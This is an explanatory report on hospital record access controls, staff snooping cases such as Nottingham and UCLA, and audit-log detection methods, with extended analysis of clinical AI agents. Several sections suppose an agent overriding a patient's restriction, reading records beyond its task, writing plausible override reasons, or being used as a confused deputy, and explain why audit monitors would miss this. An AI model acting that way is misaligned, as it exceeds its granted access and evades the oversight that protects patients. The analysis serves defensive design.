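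These figures are more than ten years old and come from a country where the care-relationship rule produces many warnings. A US hospital that restricts only a few charts should see far fewer. But the reasons staff gave at Sørlandet are still useful. Quality assurance accounted for 10,031 openings, enquiries from a patient's clinician for 6,733, and document requests from public bodies, legal authorities and insurers for 4,375. Much of this was office work that the automatic rules didn't cover. Secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than 8.

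Review suffers first when overrides become routine. Norway's code of conduct requires hospitals to follow up every emergency override as an incident. At Sørlandet's rate of three a day, one person could do that. Reviewing 54,096 general exceptions a month, at two minutes each, would take about 1,800 hours, the work of roughly a dozen full-time staff. Røstad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the stated reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the most frequent users did not choose their reason deliberately. Of 17 heavy users interviewed there, about half called the procedure irritating and the rest said one gets used to it.

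The same habit appears with the locked cabinets that nurses take medicines from. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, cites studies in which frequent non-urgent overrides bypassed the pharmacist's check.

Frequent overrides can also lead a hospital to loosen its ordinary access rules. Sørlandet gave staff wider default access than it had first wanted, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Røstad and Edsberg suggest a better response, which is to treat the informative reasons staff give for overrides as a list of needs that the access rules should cover. A hospital that sees thousands of overrides for insurers' requests could write a rule for that task that limits what staff can open. The remaining overrides might then be few enough to review.

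Porto's experience suggests that a rare warning can still change behaviour. Over eight months, doctors met the warning 1,010 times and turned back 448 times, mostly by closing the browser. Ferreira takes this as evidence that the warning filters out unauthorised access. That is probably true of some of the 448, but the study did not check whether the doctors who turned back needed the report. In 44 of the 562 accesses that went ahead, the user wrote that they were the patient's own doctor, and in 30 that they had ordered the test, so the list of 11 authorised doctors was too short. Deterrence can also stop legitimate reading. In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, 5% and 15% of staff said that logging had kept them from reading information they should have read.

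### Releasing only what the emergency calls for

An override often opens far more than the emergency requires. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose a narrower release for cases in which the patient can't give consent. It works as follows:

1. The clinician logs in, identifies the patient biometrically, and connects devices that send readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation.
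2. The software tests the readings against fixed criteria for each emergency state, such as hypoxia (too little oxygen). Several states can be active at once.
3. A fixed table links each state to tags on the patient's past episodes of care. The software permits every tag that has a link to at least one active state.
4. A separate authority checks the request and issues a signed token that names the clinician, the patient, the permitted tags and a time limit.
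5. The record system returns the episodes that carry at least one permitted tag, and logs the use of the token. The clinician's software assembles these episodes into a short brief.

If S is the set of active states and E is the set of approved pairs of state and tag, the permitted tags are L = {l : (s, l) ∈ E for some s ∈ S}. The formula doesn't include the patient's consent settings, so a patient's restriction can't block or narrow an emergency release.

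Muslim and Grégoire tested the release on synthetic records of 500 and 1,000 elements, in six emergencies: trauma, cardiac arrest, hypoxia, anaphylaxis, stroke and hypoglycaemia. The system disclosed between 7% and 22% of the smaller record and between 4.5% and 14.6% of the larger one. These percentages measure only how much the system withheld, so one that released a random tenth of each record would have scored about as well. No clinician judged whether the withheld parts mattered.

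This design might not help Ms Brandt, because her fast pulse and breathlessness may not meet the criteria for any of the six states. If her oxygen were low enough to count as hypoxia, the system would release the letter only if someone had tagged that episode suitably, and the hospital in Essen found its own labels too unreliable to filter by. The system also releases whole episodes, so the record of the termination would come with that of the clot. Still, the override suits software users well in one respect, because readings from a device open the chart and the user doesn't have to write a persuasive reason.

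### When the user is an agent

The restriction also applies to agents if the hospital enforces it on the server. If the warning appears only on the EHR's screens, an agent that reads through FHIR could retrieve Ms Brandt's letter without triggering it.

Warnings work on people largely because people fear the consequences. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a controlled trial, found that an email after a first unauthorised access was 95% effective in preventing repeats. An agent has no job to lose, and a warning is only more text in the model's input. The model may well stop if it has been trained or instructed to, but the hospital would then be relying on the model to comply. The hospital would do better to have the server refuse the request.

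The reason field works less well, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any request. "Breathless patient; an earlier clot would change the triage level" is a good reason to open Ms Brandt's letter, but it would apply equally to every breathless patient in the department. Reviewers can sometimes spot a careless or odd explanation from staff, but an agent's explanations would probably all read well. The hospital could instead fill the field with facts that the agent doesn't write, such as the assigned task, the user who started it and monitor readings.

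Requiring the password again adds no protection when the agent holds a stored credential, unless a person has to type it. A time limit also adds little, because an agent could read most charts several times in an hour. Limiting the number of documents it can open would restrain it more.

Review is still useful when agents use the override, and in one respect it could achieve more than it does with staff. A hospital that finds a fault in an agent can change the permissions of every copy the same day, rather than correcting a single nurse who misused the override. But agents can produce overrides much faster than secretaries can, and those entries would compete for the same reviewers' time.

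### Three designs at 3 a.m.

Suppose Ms Brandt arrives at 3 a.m., and the hospital has put the discharge letter behind break-the-glass at her request. The nurse and both doctors are treating a cardiac arrest. Until someone is free, an agent has to propose her place in the queue using her age, complaint and pulse. It can see that a restricted document exists but can't read it.

**The agent may never override.** The agent has to work without reading the letter. It can ask Ms Brandt whether she has ever had a blood clot. She is awake and can answer truthfully without mentioning the termination, so asking her is the least intrusive way to find out. But she may be too frightened or breathless to answer well, and an unconscious patient couldn't answer at all. As a fallback, the agent could propose level 2 whenever a restricted document might change the result. That protects Ms Brandt, but if many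 patients have restricted documents, the department will fill up with level 2 cases that should be level 3. The agent should also tell the nurse that it left a document unread, so that she can open it herself when she is free.

**The agent may ask a named clinician.** Security engineers favour this approach for powerful computer accounts. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends emergency accounts with no standing permissions, approval by several people, and an immediate alert to the security team. Asking a clinician would suit Ms Brandt well on an ordinary afternoon, when someone who knows her condition would decide whether to open the letter. At 3 a.m. the request goes unanswered, and the hospital needs a rule for what happens next. Treating silence as refusal leads back to the first design after a delay, while treating it as consent lets the agent override whenever the department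 is busy. An on-call doctor at home could answer, but she would know little more about Ms Brandt than the agent's summary told her, and after ten such calls she might approve the request without reading the summary.

Approval can also come after an override. *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025) describes an emergency access grant between human doctors that names two physicians, includes a justification code and expires. Either physician can confirm it later, within a fixed period. If an agent used this kind of grant, a named person would have to review the override afterwards, but the review wouldn't prevent a bad override from happening.

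**The agent may override within a budget.** The hospital might allow it to open one restricted document per emergency patient and have a person review each use the next day. The agent opens the letter, finds the clot and proposes level 2, and the nurse sees the reason as soon as she returns. This is the only one of the three designs that reliably gets the fact from the record when nobody is available, if the agent picks the right document. If the titles are vague, it may use up its budget on the counselling notes. The agent also overrides Ms Brandt's explicit request before a person has considered it, which the next day's review can't undo.

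How the hospital counts the override budget matters as much as its size. If patients shared an allowance of three overrides a night, the fourth patient to need one would get worse triage because the first three had used it up. A separate budget for each patient avoids this but doesn't cap the total, so the hospital would also need an alarm for when the total rises. People can properly review three overrides a day, which is the rate of blue-light access at Sørlandet. If the total climbed towards Sørlandet's 550 general exceptions a day, the review would become mostly a formality.

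The agent should never use the override for scheduling, prior authorisation or quality reporting, because those tasks can wait for a person. Triage is harder, but if the patient can speak, asking her directly and assigning a cautious triage level probably achieves most of what an override would, with much less intrusion on her privacy. The case for an override budget is strongest when the patient can't answer. A hospital could allow the override only when a nurse's entry or a monitor reading, neither of which the agent can write, shows that this is so.

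## Snooping cases: what authorised staff did with their access

Most charts have no break-the-glass restriction. If a role permits staff to open a chart, little except conscience and the fear of getting caught stops them from doing so out of curiosity. Hospitals in the United States and England have repeatedly found staff snooping this way, often years later and usually because an outsider asked.

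### The Nottingham attack victims

On 13 June 2023 a man killed three people in Nottingham, England, and seriously injured three others. All six victims went to the emergency department of Queen's Medical Centre. Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust, which runs the hospital, employs about 19,000 people. Its medical director, Manjeet Shehmar, later gave evidence to a public inquiry about who had opened the victims' records.

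According to the *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026), the trust granted access by role, so clinicians could open any patient's record in the systems their role allowed them to use. The trust argued that an acute hospital can't predict who will need a record, even for planned care. Its core systems had no break-the-glass function and couldn't lock an individual patient's record. The trust took no special steps to protect the victims' records after the attack.

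Staff who logged in to Careflow, the trust's main patient administration system, saw a warning that opening the records of patients "not directly in your care" was a breach and that all activity was auditable. They saw no further warning when they opened a particular patient's record. The trust's four other core systems showed no warnings.

The systems logged every access, but for more than a year nobody at the trust checked who had opened these records. In October 2024, almost 16 months after the attack, a neighbouring NHS trust requested an audit because a solicitor for the bereaved families wanted to know who had opened them. Nottingham looked only for the neighbouring trust's employees, found none and closed the case. It reopened the case in December, when the other trust identified a doctor who worked for both. That doctor had opened all three dead victims' records six days after the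 attack, during a night shift in acute medicine. Nottingham's official for patient confidentiality screened the full list of people who had opened the three records only in February 2025. Nottingham did not check the survivors' records until solicitors for two of them wrote in March 2025.

Working out who had a good reason took longer still. Managers interviewed the staff on the list, and a panel compared their answers with shift patterns and lists of who had treated the patients. Shehmar (2026) reports in *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* that 98 people had opened the dead victims' records. The panel accepted 50 of them as legitimate and sent the other 48 to an outside investigator, and nine of those turned out to have no case to answer. So about 60% of the people on the list were cleared, even though the patients were the victims of a notorious crime. A barrister reviewed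 the 50 and agreed with the panel on all of them. One had opened a record for teaching, which the barrister thought was in good faith, but the trust told the team not to teach from the records of patients they hadn't treated.

The interviews also revealed that receptionists at the hospital's main entrance had the same access as ward receptionists, so they could see clinical details their job didn't require. The trust has since limited them to non-clinical information, such as where a patient is.

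Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* lists 11 dismissals, 12 final written warnings and two first written warnings. The staff included doctors, nurses and clerks. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, took no action over the dead victims because UK data protection law covers only living people.

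The original list was also incomplete. Shehmar (2026) states in *Third Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* that the trust ran 455 IT systems and at first audited only the five core ones. A later audit covered four more systems and parts of the original five that the trust had missed. It found another 50 people who had opened the dead victims' records and another 542 who had opened the survivors'. Many of the 542 may have had good reason, since the survivors needed treatment long after the attack, but by May 2026 the trust had not yet investigated them.

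### Celebrities, security guards and a royal patient

UCLA Health System in Los Angeles also faced complaints from outside. HHS's *UCLA Health System Settle Potential Violations* describes two, made on behalf of celebrity patients, which alleged that employees had repeatedly looked at their records without a permissible reason. ProPublica's *UCLA Health System pays $865,000 to settle celebrity privacy allegations* reports that the snooping took place between 2005 and 2008 and extended to many other patients. California Healthline's *UCLA Health System Agrees To Pay $865K Over Privacy Breaches* dates the complaints to 2009, so some of the access was up to four years old before HHS began to investigate.

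UCLA settled in 2011 for $865,500 and agreed to a corrective plan. According to Hunton's *HHS Announces $865,500 Settlement with UCLA Health System for HIPAA Violations*, investigators faulted UCLA for failing to train its employees and for weak security measures. They also faulted it for not sanctioning the employees who had snooped.

At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state, 23 security guards in the emergency department allegedly used their own logins to open the records of 419 patients, according to The Hospitalist (2023). The guards could see names, addresses, insurance information and some treatment notes. A guard may need to know who is in the department, but it is hard to think of a duty that requires treatment notes. The hospital paid $240,000, about $570 per patient, in a settlement HHS announced in *Snooping in Medical Records by Hospital Security Guards*. Melanie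 Fontes Rainer, who led the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, called such access "a recurring issue across the healthcare industry", according to IAPP's *OCR issues $240K fine over records snooping* (2023).

The London Clinic, a private hospital, reported a breach in March 2024, two months after the Princess of Wales had abdominal surgery there. In June 2026 the ICO (2026) formally cautioned a former healthcare professional for deliberately misusing medical information and offering to disclose it for financial gain. The ICO did not name the patient, but The Jerusalem Post and other outlets linked the case to the princess. The clinic noticed its breach far sooner than Nottingham or UCLA noticed theirs, though the criminal investigation took more than two years. The ICO found no failings at the clinic serious enough for enforcement.

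Three more English cases became public in 2026. About 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened a seriously injured child's records without proper justification, according to SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026). In Bristol, at least five staff may have opened the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager, after his death in 2016. *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager’s records* (Dean, 2026) reports that two nurses and a nursing student are under formal investigation and that a doctor has self-referred to the medical regulator. The East Suffolk and North Essex trust suspended ten employees or removed them from duty over access to the records of a three-year-old, Noah Woods, according to The News International's *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records* (2026).

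The NHS has responded by treating individual staff more harshly. Its July 2026 guidance tells hospitals to report offenders to the ICO and the police. By September, staff suspected of snooping faced immediate suspension, according to *NHS Staff who Snoop on Patient Records face Immediate Suspension* (Manga, 2026).

### Why valid access went unnoticed

In Nottingham, UCLA and Yakima, staff read records through accounts their employers had given them, and the systems treated this as ordinary work. Opening one more chart during a shift leaves none of the signs that a stolen password might, such as a login from an unusual place.

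Snooping also doesn't disturb patients' care, so they have no reason to suspect it unless something else gives them one, as fame or publicity did in several of these cases. The Nottingham families had a solicitor, and the celebrities at UCLA could guess that people would be curious about them. Ms Brandt has neither advantage, so if a clerk read her discharge letter out of curiosity, she would probably never ask who had opened it.

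This makes it hard to judge how common snooping is. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, calls it rare. But *Curiosity is not an excuse* (Arnold, 2026) draws partly on breaches that organisations report, and they can report only the breaches they find. The well-known cases are also a skewed sample, because when a patient is in the news, staff are more likely to look at the record and someone is more likely to check for snooping. Many of the incidents that Nottingham's data protection officer recorded involved one employee and one record, such as a relative's.

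In the English cases the penalties fell mainly on individuals, through dismissals, warnings, suspensions and a caution. In the two American cases HHS settled with the hospital, and at UCLA the hospital's leniency towards its staff was part of the complaint against it. Punishing individuals deters snooping only if staff expect to be caught. Punishing the hospital gives it a reason to narrow roles that allow too much access, as the Nottingham receptionists' role did whether or not any of them had snooped.

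Warnings sent to a particular person seem to work better than general ones. The trial of warning emails described earlier found that they prevented most repeat offences, but it provides little evidence about first offences, and the hospital has to detect the first access before it can send the email. In Nottingham, staff opened the victims' records despite the notice on Careflow and a poster campaign in 2022. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the notice and posters deterred others. Arnold has seen timely messages from senior leaders work as "a genuinely effective deterrent" after a serious local incident, but offers no figures. An email the next morning probably works because it shows the recipient that someone noticed the access, which a notice at every login can't do.

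### How far the comparison with agents goes

The receptionists are the closest human parallel to a clinical AI agent. They apparently had ward access because someone had given them an existing role that roughly fitted their job. A hospital can easily do the same with an agent, by giving it the triage nurse's access or an older program's account. The excess access then remains until someone compares the role with the job. In Nottingham, that happened only after a killing, a solicitor's letter and an investigation. The remedy was then a fairly simple change to the receptionists' permissions.

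The comparison also holds for access that nobody notices, although an agent's is harder to detect. If an agent read Ms Brandt's counselling notes, no colleague could see them open on a screen, and no gossip would reach her later. Hospitals that depend on complaints to discover excess reading will therefore detect very little of it by their agents.

Staff who snoop and AI agents that read too much differ in motive. Curiosity makes human snooping somewhat predictable, because staff look up celebrities, relatives and people in the news. Hospitals can therefore watch the charts most likely to tempt staff. Nottingham now checks the attack victims' records every two weeks. An agent's excess reading is spread across whichever charts its tasks involve, regardless of how prominent the patient is, so a watch list of prominent patients would catch almost none of it.

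The agent's lack of a motive also changes the harm. Snooping hurts partly because a particular person now knows. At the school gate, Ms Brandt might meet the clerk who read about her termination. A hospital could reasonably argue that a page the agent read and never used harmed her less than if a colleague had read it. The argument is weaker if the page passes to the company that hosts the model, or remains in a stored transcript that an engineer or an intruder can open later. The Nottingham trust found no evidence that staff had extracted or disclosed any records, but an agent has to send a record's text to a model in order to read it.

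Shame and the fear of dismissal don't deter an agent either, so the English approach of punishing individuals would have to target the people who configured the agent or left it running. That may be difficult, because the offence Arnold describes requires someone to access personal data "knowingly or recklessly", and a manager who never checked what the agent read might be careless without meeting that test. The American settlements offer a better model, since they put the cost on the organisation that drew up the roles, though it is unclear whether $570 per patient is enough to change a hospital's behaviour.

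Investigators would also have to work differently with agents. Nottingham's process relied on asking people why they had opened a record and checking the answer against shifts and care lists. An agent's own explanation would be much weaker evidence. But a hospital can run an agent through the same task a hundred times on a test record, change one instruction and see whether the extra reading stops, which it can't do with a doctor.

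An agent that uses a record beyond its original purpose is more like staff who do so out of habit to finish their work than staff who commit a crime by looking out of curiosity. Browne Jacobson's *New NHS guidance on unlawfully accessing patient records* addresses staff who use access granted for care to handle complaints, legal defence or disciplinary matters, and says they should check with their organisation before using records for a new purpose. These staff have a job to do and can already open the record. The agent that reuses Ms Brandt's letter to screen her for a research study is in much the same position, except that it won't check unless someone has built that step in.

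### When a person snoops through an agent

Suppose a booking clerk lives next door to Ms Brandt and asks the hospital's agent why she was in hospital seven years ago. The agent searches the notes using its own account, finds the discharge letter and tells the clerk about the clot and the termination. The access log has an entry for the agent opening the letter but none for the clerk.

The clerk's own login would have shown only Ms Brandt's contact details, referral and appointments. The agent's account could read the notes, so the clerk used its wider permissions to get around a limit the hospital had set correctly. Security engineers call a program that can be misused in this way a confused deputy. The simplest defence is to give the agent no more access than the person asking has, though this wouldn't stop a nurse whose role already gives access to the whole chart.

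An investigation like Nottingham's could easily miss the clerk. The trust can search its logs by employee or by patient, but a search for the clerk's name would return nothing, and one for Ms Brandt's would return the agent. The agent may open thousands of charts for good reasons, and the trust can't compare them with its ward or shift because it has neither.

The evidence may exist in another log, such as the one Duke's Scout keeps of each task and the user who ran it. But someone has to know about this second log and check it, and Nottingham at first audited five of 455 systems. The log also has to be kept long enough. The UCLA complaints concerned access up to four years old, and some of the access in Bristol may date back up to ten years. If the agent's supplier deletes users' requests after a few months, the link to the clerk is lost too.

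A careful snooper would also word the request as work: "Summarise this patient's history for her appointment." The clerk would get the same answer, and the stored request would look innocent. Investigators would then have to find out whether there was an appointment and whether preparing the summary was part of the clerk's job.

If the agent instead works under the user's login, the log names only the user, which can put an innocent person at risk. For example, a doctor might ask whether clots run in Ms Brandt's family, and the agent might open her mother's record, which the doctor neither requested nor saw. To an auditor, the doctor appears to have opened the chart of someone who isn't their patient. If the hospital's policy is immediate suspension, the doctor could be sent home before anyone checked what the agent had done. In an interview, the doctor couldn't explain the access because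 they didn't know about it.

Once staff know that agents sometimes open records nobody asked for, a snooper who is caught can blame the agent, and the hospital can't simply dismiss that explanation. A log entry that identifies both the person and the agent, and includes the request as the person typed it, would settle many of these disputes, but not all. A doctor might type "Check the family history" as an ordinary clinical question, or because the doctor knows the patient's mother and wants the agent to open her chart.

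## How access logs are audited, and what changes when agents fill them

A hospital relies on the contents of its logs to settle such disputes. The HIPAA Security Rule requires audit controls, which *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes as mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI. The rule doesn't list the fields a log entry must have. Hospitals and EHR suppliers had human staff in mind when they designed their logs, as did researchers when they developed ways to search them.

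### What one entry contains

*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces rows from the audit log of an Epic EHR. One of them reads as follows:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Worker ID | B | Whose login opened the chart |
| Patient ID | 2 | Whose chart it was |
| Action | CHART REVIEW NOTES | Which kind of screen the worker opened |
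| Timestamp | 12/3/2020 06:34:41 | When it happened |

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) report in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that the University of Michigan's EHR logged the same four things. Many logs also record where the user connected from. The row shows that worker B looked at patient 2's notes, but not which notes or why.

*eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* describes an industry profile for audit trails that should let a hospital answer two main questions: which patients' records a given user opened, and which users opened a given patient's record. Those were also the questions in Nottingham, and neither concerns a particular page within a record.

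The logs are also far too long to read. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee recorded about 1.8 million accesses on a typical workday. Auditors need software to pick out the entries worth checking.

### Fixed rules

The simplest software compares each log entry with the hospital's staff and patient databases. It raises an alert if the employee and the patient share a surname, an address or a department, or if they live close to each other. Another common rule flags access to famous patients' charts. If the clerk who lives next door to Ms Brandt opened her chart under the clerk's own login, the neighbour rule would catch it. The rules would miss the same access by a former partner with a different surname who lives across town.

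Vanderbilt's rules produced more than 30,000 alerts per workday, or about 1.7% of accesses. Yan and colleagues examined four rules over 28 workdays in 2017, counting each pair of employee and patient only once a day. On average, 183 pairs a day shared only a surname, 114 were only neighbours, 32 were only co-workers, and about 90 matched in more than one way. The study did not establish how many alerts were real violations, so these figures measure workload, not accuracy.

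Yan and colleagues then asked which alerts to check when there isn't time for all of them. In their model, snoopers know the audit policy and choose the record with the best balance of benefit and risk. Always checking the most serious type of alert first worked badly, because snoopers could predict it and choose a type that auditors rarely reached. Randomizing the order worked better. With at least 90 checks a day, no snooper in the model found it worthwhile to look. The model's costs and benefits were made up, and the result assumes that snoopers weigh the risk of getting caught, which agents don't do.

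### Classifiers trained on past cases

A supervised classifier learns from accesses that privacy officers have already judged. Each access is represented as a list of features, such as the employee's job, whether the patient visited recently, and whether the two share a surname. The classifier adjusts the weight of each feature until its scores fit the officers' judgements, then scores new accesses.

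Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, added a technique that online shops use to recommend products. A shop predicts a customer's rating of a film from that customer's other ratings and other people's ratings of the film. Here, the "rating" is how suspicious it is for user u to open patient p's record:

score = f(w·φ + α<sub>u</sub>·β<sub>p</sub> + γ<sub>u</sub> + δ<sub>p</sub> + μ)

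The term w·φ is the ordinary weighted sum of features. The terms γ<sub>u</sub> and δ<sub>p</sub> capture how often violations involve this user and this patient, and α<sub>u</sub>·β<sub>p</sub> captures the pairing of the two. μ is a baseline, and f turns the total into a prediction. If someone has already snooped in a patient's chart, that patient gets a higher δ<sub>p</sub>, which makes the next access look more suspicious.

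The data came from two Boston hospitals, which logged 34.1 million accesses in six months of 2009. Security experts labelled only 1,504 of them, with about one violation for every seven proper accesses. Menon and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed existing ones. But the experts tended to pick suspicious employees and then sample their accesses, so each employee's labelled accesses were either all violations or all proper. Because a model could have scored perfectly by memorising names, Menon and colleagues removed the individual identifiers and kept only broader groups of users and patients. The hospital data therefore could not fully test the idea of learning each person's habits.

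Officers also tended to label the conspicuous cases. A classifier trained on those labels learns to detect what officers already notice, and it would have no examples of an agent reading more than it needed unless someone had looked for them.

### Patterns of shared patients

Anomaly detection doesn't need labels. It learns what normal use looks like and flags what doesn't fit. People who work together tend to open the same charts, so a version Chen and Malin proposed in 2011 infers social structures from the log and looks for users who fit poorly into them.

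Fabbri and LeFevre use a related calculation to find groups of colleagues. If k users opened a patient's chart, that patient adds 1/k² to the tie between any two of them. A patient whom only two people saw therefore says more about their working relationship than one whom the whole hospital saw. The tie between two users u and v is the total over the patients they share:

W(u, v) = Σ 1/k<sub>p</sub>²

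In Fabbri and LeFevre's example, users 0, 1 and 2 opened patient A's chart, 0 and 2 opened B's, 1 and 2 opened C's, and 2 and 3 opened D's. The tie between users 0 and 2 is 1/9 for patient A plus 1/4 for patient B, or about 0.36. Users 0 and 1 share only patient A, so their tie is 0.11. A clustering algorithm puts users 0, 1 and 2 in one group. A detector could then flag users with weak ties to every group, or accesses to charts that nobody else in the user's group has opened. It would tend to wrongly flag a nurse who covers a different ward each week, and it would probably miss a nurse who snoops on a patient in her own ward.

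Menon and colleagues point out that neither Chen and Malin nor Fabbri and LeFevre tested their methods on real accesses that officers had labelled, so the studies don't show how well the methods detect actual violations.

Newer work has the same difficulty. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct log entries. The network learns to reconstruct ordinary entries well, so a large error suggests an unusual one. It achieved an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means it caught every anomaly with no false alarms. But the log was synthetic, and Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that tests on real audit logs are rare.

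### Searching for an explanation

Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for a reason for each access, rather than looking for suspicious ones, and leaves auditors with the accesses for which it finds no reason. They realized that the reason is usually somewhere else in the hospital's database.

An explanation template is a database query that must trace a path from the patient in the log entry back to the user. The simplest one searches for an appointment with the same patient and the same doctor:

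`Log.Patient = Appointments.Patient AND Appointments.Doctor = Log.User`

If the query finds a match, the software can turn it into a sentence such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on 1 January." An appointment with another doctor isn't enough, because it doesn't connect Alice to Dr Dave. A longer path can link the two doctors through their department, or link a nurse to the doctor she works with.

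The test used one week of Michigan data, with 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Basic templates explained about 90% of accesses, mostly because the same user had opened the same chart before. By that standard, a snooper's second look at a chart would also count as explained. Among first accesses, appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11%, largely because appointments list the doctor but not the nurses. Adding the groups of colleagues raised the total to over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the week. If the rest of the week was similar, up to 270,000 accesses would still be unexplained.

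Fabbri and LeFevre had no known violations to test against, so they mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. When they used the broad groups of colleagues they preferred, over 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. This test is easy because a random employee and a random patient almost never have a link in the database, whereas a curious colleague on the patient's ward does.

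Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, applied a similar idea to records shared by several hospitals. One rule flags access from another provider that no referral explains, and others flag odd hours, very long sessions and access long after discharge. On 500 synthetic sessions with 99 planted anomalies, Hoang reports that the rules caught every anomaly in one analysis and none in another. On a larger and messier set, they caught about half. Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for entries it can separate from the rest with a few random splits, raised fewer alerts but caught only 23% of anomalies in the first set and 9% in the second. About a fifth of the sessions in each set were anomalies. Real violations are much rarer, which greatly affects how useful any detector is.

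### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital logs 1,000,000 accesses, of which 100 are improper. Its detector catches 90% of the improper ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the proper ones. That would be a very good result compared with the studies above.

The detector finds 90 of the 100 improper accesses. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alerts. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are right, or 0.9%. In general, if N is the number of accesses, m the number of improper ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

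share of alerts that are right = dm / (dm + f(N − m))

Now the hospital introduces agents, which add 9,000,000 reads. Suppose all of them are proper and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The agents then add 90,000 false alerts and no true ones, bringing the total number of false alerts to 99,999. The share of alerts that are correct falls to 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. At ten minutes per alert, the review would grow from about 1,700 hours to 16,700. The detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to keep the number of false alerts where it was.

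The hospital could remove the agents' entries before running the detector. That would bring the workload back to 10,089 alerts, but nobody would check what the agents read.

The example also assumes that improper access is rare, which is reasonable for snooping but may not be for agents. If an agent opened something unnecessary in one task out of twenty, a detector would be the wrong tool. An auditor could instead review 200 tasks chosen at random, expect about ten to show excess reading, and estimate the rate from that sample. The sample wouldn't identify every affected patient, but it could show how often the agent reads too much and in which kinds of task, which is mostly what a hospital needs to know to correct the agent's configuration.

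### Why these methods miss an agent's excess reading

An agent has no surname, home address or relatives, so most fixed rules can't apply to it. A rule for famous patients would still apply, but it would flag the agent every time it did its job for one of them.

Methods based on shared patients have a more awkward problem, because an agent that opens many charts also distorts the measured ties between human staff. If an agent opens all four charts in Fabbri and LeFevre's example, the tie between users 0 and 2 falls from 0.36 to 0.17, because each chart now has one more reader. Every user's tie to the agent is also at least as strong as their tie to any colleague, which makes the real groups harder to see. A hospital can avoid this by leaving agents out of the calculation, provided the log shows which entries are theirs.

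Explanation-based auditing should catch one form of scope creep, in which the agent opens the record of someone like Ms Brandt's mother, who has no appointment and no link to the doctor to explain the access. But the hospital gives the agent a task that concerns Ms Brandt, so the same valid explanation covers everything it reads in her own record, from her kidney value to her counselling notes.

Human staff can exploit this gap too. A nurse, for example, can read far more of her own patient's chart than she needs. The methods don't flag this because they are designed to check whether someone had a reason to open a particular patient's chart. For an agent, it is more useful to check whether it had a reason to read each item in the chart.

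A hospital could try to extend the templates to individual items. A request for a kidney value before a scan would explain why the agent opened a creatinine result, but not why it opened the counselling notes. This should work for narrow tasks, but triage is much harder because almost anything in a record might matter. Ms Brandt's clot isn't in her coded diagnoses, so no query could link her breathlessness to the discharge letter, and the software would flag the letter even though it was the most useful document the agent opened.

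Reuse for a new purpose is harder still to detect. When the agent opens the letter for triage and again to screen Ms Brandt for a research study, it creates two nearly identical log entries. A template for repeat accesses would even count the first access as justification for the second.

### What an agent's log entry would need

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that EHR audit logs don't capture the use of AI models. The invented entry below shows the record a hospital would need of one tool call in Ms Brandt's triage.

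| Field | Entry | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Triage agent, version 3.2 | Which program to correct or switch off |
| Human principal | Nurse 4471 | Who started the task |
| Task | Propose a triage level for visit 88213 | What to compare the reading with |
| Purpose | Treatment | Whether the agent reused data for something else |
| Request | Search all notes for "clot" or "embolism" | Whether the agent searched narrowly or asked for everything |
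| Items returned | Discharge letter 1093, counselling note 220 | What reached the model |
| Decision | Allowed under triage policy, version 5 | Which rule permitted it |
| Time and run | 03:12:08, run 5567 | Which other calls belong to the same task |

The human principal is the person the agent acts for. An agent that runs on a schedule also needs one, such as the manager responsible for it.

Several published designs contain parts of this entry. Noori and colleagues' protocol, MedLog, has nine core fields, including the model, user, patient and inputs, and can link the steps of one run. It requires hospitals to identify whatever process called the model, but to identify the people further up the chain only "when possible". A hospital could follow the protocol and still not know that a clerk had asked the question. Noori and colleagues tested MedLog at four sites and collected more than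 three million records, mainly from a model that predicts whether patients will attend appointments. The tests show that hospitals can log AI at that volume, but not that the records would reveal when an agent had read more than it needed.

*ClinGuard* (2026) comes closer to recording the items themselves. Its record includes the type of task, the event that triggered it, the policies that applied and pointers to the FHIR data the system saw. Storing pointers instead of copies of the text avoids creating another store of sensitive records, such as discharge letters, to protect. The record also includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. If someone later edits a document, the pointer may lead to the new version, but the hash will show that it differs from what the agent saw.

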